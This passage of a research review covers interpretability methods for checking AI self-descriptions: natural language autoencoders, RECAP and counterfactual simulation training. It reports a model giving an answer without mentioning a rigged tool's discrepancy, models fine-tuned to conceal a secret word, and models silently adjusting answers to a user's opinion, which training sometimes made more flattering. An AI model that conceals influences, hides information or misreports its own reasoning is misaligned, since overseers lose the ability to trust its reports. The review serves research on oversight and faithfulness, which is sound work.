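where ĥₑ comes from the edited description, ĥₒ from the original, and α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

An edit full of mouse-related words might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that named no number the model could copy. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. But the model's original preference for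 even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

In a third case, the descriptions came close to revealing a sequence of steps. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. But the researchers pieced this account together from descriptions at several points in the text, and it doesn't explain how the model calculated 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method can't currently reveal the algorithms a model implements.

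The descriptions also contain false claims. In the couplet experiment, some mentioned earlier lines that did not exist. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The reconstructions improved during training, but false claims stayed about equally common.

### Identifying an activation without saying what it does

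Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation. Their example is a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the reconstruction will be just as good without the second. It could also be just as good with a false second claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

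The second part is the procedural report, because it is about how the model is producing its output. The first part describes only what the activation responds to, so a high score is not evidence that the model decided to soften anything.

Šekrst and Geld also discuss the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. Only the first phrase describes how Texas entered the computation, but a reconstructor that needed only the concept of Texas could use either equally well. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues tested the role of Texas directly. They intervened to replace it with California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

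Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input text from descriptions and found that removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. This is some evidence that true descriptions reconstruct better. But removing a false claim on a related subject did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld think this is to be expected if a description scores well when its wording produces an activation close to the right one, whether or not the wording is true. The test also covered only claims about the input, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

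Steering is better evidence, but it has limits too. In the experiment with even numbers, editing the description changed the model's choice, so the activation that the edit altered must influence that choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that this activation could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, all of which could respond to steering in the same way.

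This objection shows that the reconstruction score should not be treated as a test of faithfulness. It is weaker against the published case studies, where researchers used the descriptions as hypotheses and checked them by other means. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that such checks are hardest in the cases that matter most, such as finding out whether a model secretly pursues a goal or believes it is being tested. They propose editing the part of a description about what the activation does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is not evidence for that part. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the edited description implies.

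### False wording that passes the test

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. Dingeto replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and recorded the drop in the reconstruction score:

drop = r(z) − r(z′)

Dingeto tested descriptions from a published autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B by making one claim at a time false and measuring the change in the reconstruction score, which is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Making a claim false lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims.

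The reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to have relied on the text's general subject. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the method can miss claims that do matter. When Dingeto tested a similar method on topics known to be in the activation, it detected only 28% of them. Many of the specific facts also seemed to be missing from the activation, in which case no verbaliser could have reported them reliably.

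Verbalisers can be more specific when one concept dominates the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested published autoencoders for four models, including the same Qwen model. When they combined activations for words in analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the descriptions named the expected fourth word 80–87% of the time at the most informative position. They also compared models with versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference in activations revealed the word for most of these versions, even before the fine-tuned model had written anything.

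Dingeto's other experiments used artificial stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the correct description of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes. These are false words that the reconstructor has learned to interpret, as if "red" had come to mean that a seller was offering a lamp. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser, true claims still worked, but the share of coded words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

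The proposed remedy, RECAP, trains the target model itself, not the networks that describe it. While the target learns to predict text, small extra components learn to read chosen facts from its activations:

total loss = prediction loss + w × reading loss

where w sets how much the second goal counts. This pushes the target to store those facts in a form that is easy to read. In the artificial scenes, newly trained verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of the words a verbaliser stated were true, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate probe could rank a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, up from 82%.

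But RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and developers must apply it during training. It also shows what a model stores, which may differ from what the model uses. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A model could store the digit sum of 4,374 in a readable form and still test the number by dividing.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

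Other researchers reward explanations for predicting what a model does, using the idea behind the simulatability tests. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this to the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In their main experiments, a question contains a hint, such as the user's opinion, and has only two possible answers. A second model reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint:

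score = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, otherwise 0

where x is the question with the hint, r is the reasoning, y is the answer, x′ is the question without the hint, y′ is the model's actual answer to it, and g is the second model's prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to be open about the hint. If the rewritten version leads to a correct prediction, training makes it more likely and the original less likely.

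In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed, without writing that the user's opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it first wrote an argument that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's opinion, and again agreed with the user.

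A model that always confessed to following the hint would catch every real influence but also raise many false alarms. Hase and Potts therefore combined the share of real influences detected with the false-alarm rate:

combined score = √(share detected × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Training raised the detection rate on a dataset of logical inferences from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. If the false-alarm rate were exactly 3%, the combined score would be √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 0.92. The combined score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. Performance also improved on hints that were not in the training data, so the models had learned more than a few fixed admissions.

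The results were much weaker when the altered question was a related one without a hint. Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from answers that had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. Training on hints did not help with related questions, or vice versa. Training on hints also did little for hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. If the model had learned to recognise whatever influenced its answer, its reports of both kinds of hint should have improved.

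There is also some doubt about why the new reports are true. The reasoning comes before the answer, so the sentence about adjusting to the user's opinion may now help produce the answer. Training may have moved the decision to follow the user from inside the network into the written reasoning. Readers could then see the influence, but this wouldn't show that the model can describe a process it has not written down.

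### Making descriptions and behaviour agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general version of this kind of training. They argue that developers should stop judging each answer in isolation and also train models so that related answers fit together. For two inputs, the goal is to maximise

E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, y₁ and y₂ are the model's outputs, and φ is 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One input can be a question about the model itself. If the model claims that it would refuse one request and accept another, researchers can make both requests and score the claim.

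If a model wrongly reports that users' opinions don't influence its answers, developers could train it either to report the influence or to ignore the opinions. The second option may produce a better model, but the description would then be true because the behaviour changed, which is no evidence that the model could detect its own behaviour.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistent in useless ways, such as being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They would therefore combine training for consistency with ordinary training for helpful answers. They also cite experiments in which training for consistency made some models more likely to flatter users.

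Different procedures can produce the same outputs, as the two tests for divisibility by 9 do, so a report that is consistent with a model's outputs may still describe the wrong procedure. To check the report, researchers would have to intervene on the network, as Li and colleagues did when they swapped activations. In the proposal, these experiments are one example of training for consistency.

### What it would take to train reports of steps

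The methods differ in what a successful description is about.

| Method | Source of the correct answer | What the description covers |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, features | Labels based on texts that activate the feature | Contents |
| Li and colleagues, swapped activations | The model's output after the swap | The effect of changing one activation |
| Li and colleagues, hints | The model's answer without the hint | An influence |
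| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The activation itself | Contents at one layer |
| Hase and Potts | The model's answer to an altered question | Mainly an influence |
| Pres and colleagues | The model's other outputs or an intervention | Tendencies, influences or internal effects |

None of these methods has trained a model to report, in order, the steps behind an answer. Predicting the effect of a swapped activation comes closest, because it requires information about what a particular part of the computation does. Researchers might be able to combine several such predictions into a report of steps. For 36 + 59, they could ask a trained explainer what would happen if they disrupted the path for the last digit. If it correctly predicted that the estimate near 92 would stay the same, that would be evidence against a report that the model carried the 1.

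To train a model directly to report its steps, researchers would need many examples in which they already knew the steps. Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples and suggest that the same training could work with any reliable source of correct descriptions. Circuit tracing can supply such descriptions, but Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to trace each short prompt. At two hours each, 10,000 examples would take 20,000 hours, so the training probably depends on automating this work.
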